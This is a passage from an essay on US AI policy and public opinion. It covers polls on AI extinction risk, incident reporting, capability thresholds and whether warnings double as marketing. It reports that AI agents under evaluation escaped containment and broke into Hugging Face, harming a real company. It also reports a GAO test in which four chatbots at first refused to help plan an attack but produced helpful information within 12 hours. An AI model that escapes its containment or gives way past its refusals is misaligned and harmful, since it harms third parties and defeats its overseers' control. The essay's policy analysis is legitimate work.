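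Legislation is slow, so five months is a short time to judge. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was ready seven months after Hiroshima, but the secret work behind it had begun in 1944. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and have promised hearings and bills. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than she had been a year earlier. She credited an engaged public and the example of the states.

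Even if Congress passes a law, the July incidents may not be the main cause. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centers had weighed heavily for more than half of voters, but that category covers electricity bills and construction noise as well as agents that escape control. A scandal also broke at the end of October over the possible diversion to China of products made by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. AP reported that lawmakers' sense of urgency grew in the week that Nvidia's chief executive testified. By then, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House had both voiced support for adding restrictions on chip exports to the annual defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues.

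Those restrictions would deny a technology to a rival, while the control Acheson and Lilienthal proposed would also have bound the United States. House leaders could not agree on how to limit American companies, but they readily agreed to keep the best chips from Chinese companies. This resembles Charlton's change of position in the 1930s, when he stopped asking for general disarmament and called for an air force larger than Germany's.

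### Public opinion before and after July

Most Americans polled that autumn worried that AI could threaten human survival, but fewer considered the risk high. In late September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned about such a threat (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a Politico poll taken from September 13 to 15 and reported by Blaze Media, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17 percent who thought it almost certain, 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

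These results differ by as much as 40 points within about a month, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions. Comparing one of them with an earlier poll that used different wording therefore cannot show whether fear changed. In October 2025, before the incidents, a YouGov poll for Yahoo found that 53 percent of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. That is 20 points below Quinnipiac's figure and 20 points above the one from ABC News, so fear would appear to have risen or fallen depending on which later poll was used.

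Repeated questions are more useful, and they suggest little effect. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March 2026 poll. The question concerns daily life rather than extinction, so it might have missed a growing fear of rogue AI. Still, if the break-in had transformed how Americans saw AI, their answers should have shifted somewhat.

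YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a clearer change over a longer period. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. The incidents may have contributed, but two polls three years apart cannot show when liberals changed their minds. It is also odd that incidents everyone could read about would alarm only liberals, although Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax," which gave conservatives who trusted him a reason to discount them.

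Concern about AI had already been rising for years when Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in late June, two weeks before the break-in (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). In earlier Pew surveys, the steepest rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI went from 38 to 52 percent. ChatGPT had just made the technology familiar, and no disaster had occurred. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Pew's, the share who felt more concerned than excited was again 52 percent.

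Many Americans seem to fear AI in much the same way that Eberhart's subjects feared the bomb in 1946. In the Yahoo poll, most respondents expected AI to become uncontrollable, but 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, mentioned the *Terminator* films and said he had no way of controlling what happened. He was more immediately worried that self-driving trucks would take his job.

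Support for some kind of control is nonetheless broad. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults held that view in late September, including 54 percent of Republicans, and that about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Fewer people support more drastic measures. The Politico poll found 48 percent in favor of a pause and 31 percent in favor of continuing. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, so a politician could cite public opinion to justify either slowing AI development or speeding it up.

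International control would also need support outside the United States, and American attitudes toward AI are unusual. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries and found that people in most of them felt positive about AI, while negative feelings prevailed in the United States, Egypt and Palestine (The Insider's *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе*). Anxiety was also high in Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and a few other Western countries. Gallup's researchers could not explain the pattern. Visible harm does not seem to explain it, since news of the break-in was available almost everywhere. The news site 404 Media suggested that Americans had heard too many AI developers talk about the end of the world. If so, warnings can raise fear without an incident.

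An experiment reported in 2025 supports that last point. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. As in the experiments on nuclear winter, words alone changed what people reported a few minutes later, but it is unclear how long the concern would last or whether it would change a vote.

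None of these polls measures the views of elites, on whom the claim about visible destruction depends. The closest record of their views before and after July is a few individuals' public statements. Musk warned of "civilization destruction" in 2023, and in 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly" at one in four, so both believed in the danger long before the break-in. Amodei's public call for a slower pace in September 2026 was new, but he had several possible reasons for it, including the resignations and his company's own incidents. Among officials, Hawley and Trump drew different conclusions from the same news, and Trump gave much more weight to competition with China.

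### Making danger visible without a disaster

If people respond mainly to what they have seen, governments could try to show them the danger before anyone gets hurt. The most direct way is to evaluate dangerous capabilities. Testers ask a model to do something harmful under controlled conditions and record how far it gets. At Hassan's request, the GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in this way. All four at first refused to help plan an attack, but within 12 hours each had produced information that could help someone carry one out, according to Tom's Guide. The test had no victims, but it prompted Hassan to begin planning hearings.

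Audiences can always find a reason to be unimpressed by such a test, as they could with the explosion at Bikini in 1946. OpenAI replied that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that its newer models were safer. Developers release new models faster than a public auditor can write a report, so they can nearly always give this reply, and sometimes it will be correct. Purser adds that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because outsiders understand less about why the models act as they do.

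The Hugging Face break-in also showed that demonstrations can do real harm. It began as an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, meant to show what the agents could do without hurting anyone, but a real company became the victim. Testing is probably still worth the risk, because agents with the same skills would otherwise reach customers before anyone had measured those skills. But a demonstration is harmless only if the people running it can contain the agents, and that becomes less certain as the models improve.

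Mandatory incident reporting takes a different approach, by making sure that small failures become known. Its value is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that each of ten developers has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident in a given year, independently of the others. A developer that knows only its own record has a 90 percent chance of a quiet year. If all ten must report, the chance that they learn of at least one incident is

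1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Incident reporting therefore gives everyone a larger sample than most of the students in Haifa drew. It also fits the finding that policy tends to change after several events rather than one. The California law that took effect in January 2026 already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and Trahan's revised bill would extend federal reporting. The House caucus on AI safety plans to respond rapidly to incidents, work out what caused them and inform Congress.

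A reporting rule works only if companies notice their failures and admit them, and companies have reasons to describe a failure as minor. Many members of the Biological Weapons Convention never sent the reports they had promised. Reports of small failures also can't include the catastrophe itself, so officials would again have to rely on theory to believe that a series of small break-ins makes a loss of control more likely.

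Thresholds fixed in advance are meant to settle that argument before the evidence is available. A developer or government names a measurable level of capability or size and commits to certain precautions once a model reaches it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Regulators can check the amount of computation without waiting for harm, but it is a poor measure of danger because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it.

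Thresholds based on what a model can do are closer to the real concern. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitment resembles the ranking of experiments at Asilomar. It also comes closer than anything else in AI policy to settling in advance what counts as a warning and how to respond.

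The Seoul promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own threshold. A company that reaches its threshold while its competitors continue has a strong incentive to conclude that it set the threshold wrongly. In Yudkowsky's example of the smoke-filled room, people similarly stayed because nobody wanted to be the first to leave. Thresholds would deal with this problem better if the same rule bound all the companies and someone else decided when a model had crossed it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent of Americans supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

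### Whether warnings advertise the product

When a developer publishes test results or incident reports that present its model as dangerous, it is also telling investors and customers that the model is powerful. Critics therefore see talk of extinction as partly marketing, and say that officials who repeat it are helping to sell the product. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. It released the full model that November, and the harm it had feared did not follow.

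The objection is fair about motives, but it has little bearing on whether the danger is real. Some people who give the same warning have little commercial interest in it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was comparable to Russian roulette. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, according to NDTV, so his warning probably cost him money. Executives who ask for a slower pace also invite rules that could hurt their own companies, although a company in the lead might welcome rules that hold back its competitors.

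It is also unclear whether the advertising works on the public. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many people will discount their warnings as well as their promises. Findings from a body like the GAO are harder to dismiss as marketing.

Honest warnings can encourage a race even when independent testers confirm them. In October, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems. A general or intelligence chief who agrees may want that ability for his own side, and if an auditor has confirmed it, he need not trust the company that reported it. The Franck Report made the same argument about the atomic bomb in 1945. Evaluators can limit the problem by giving governments the details and publishing only the conclusion, but other governments can still learn from the conclusion that such a system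 is possible.
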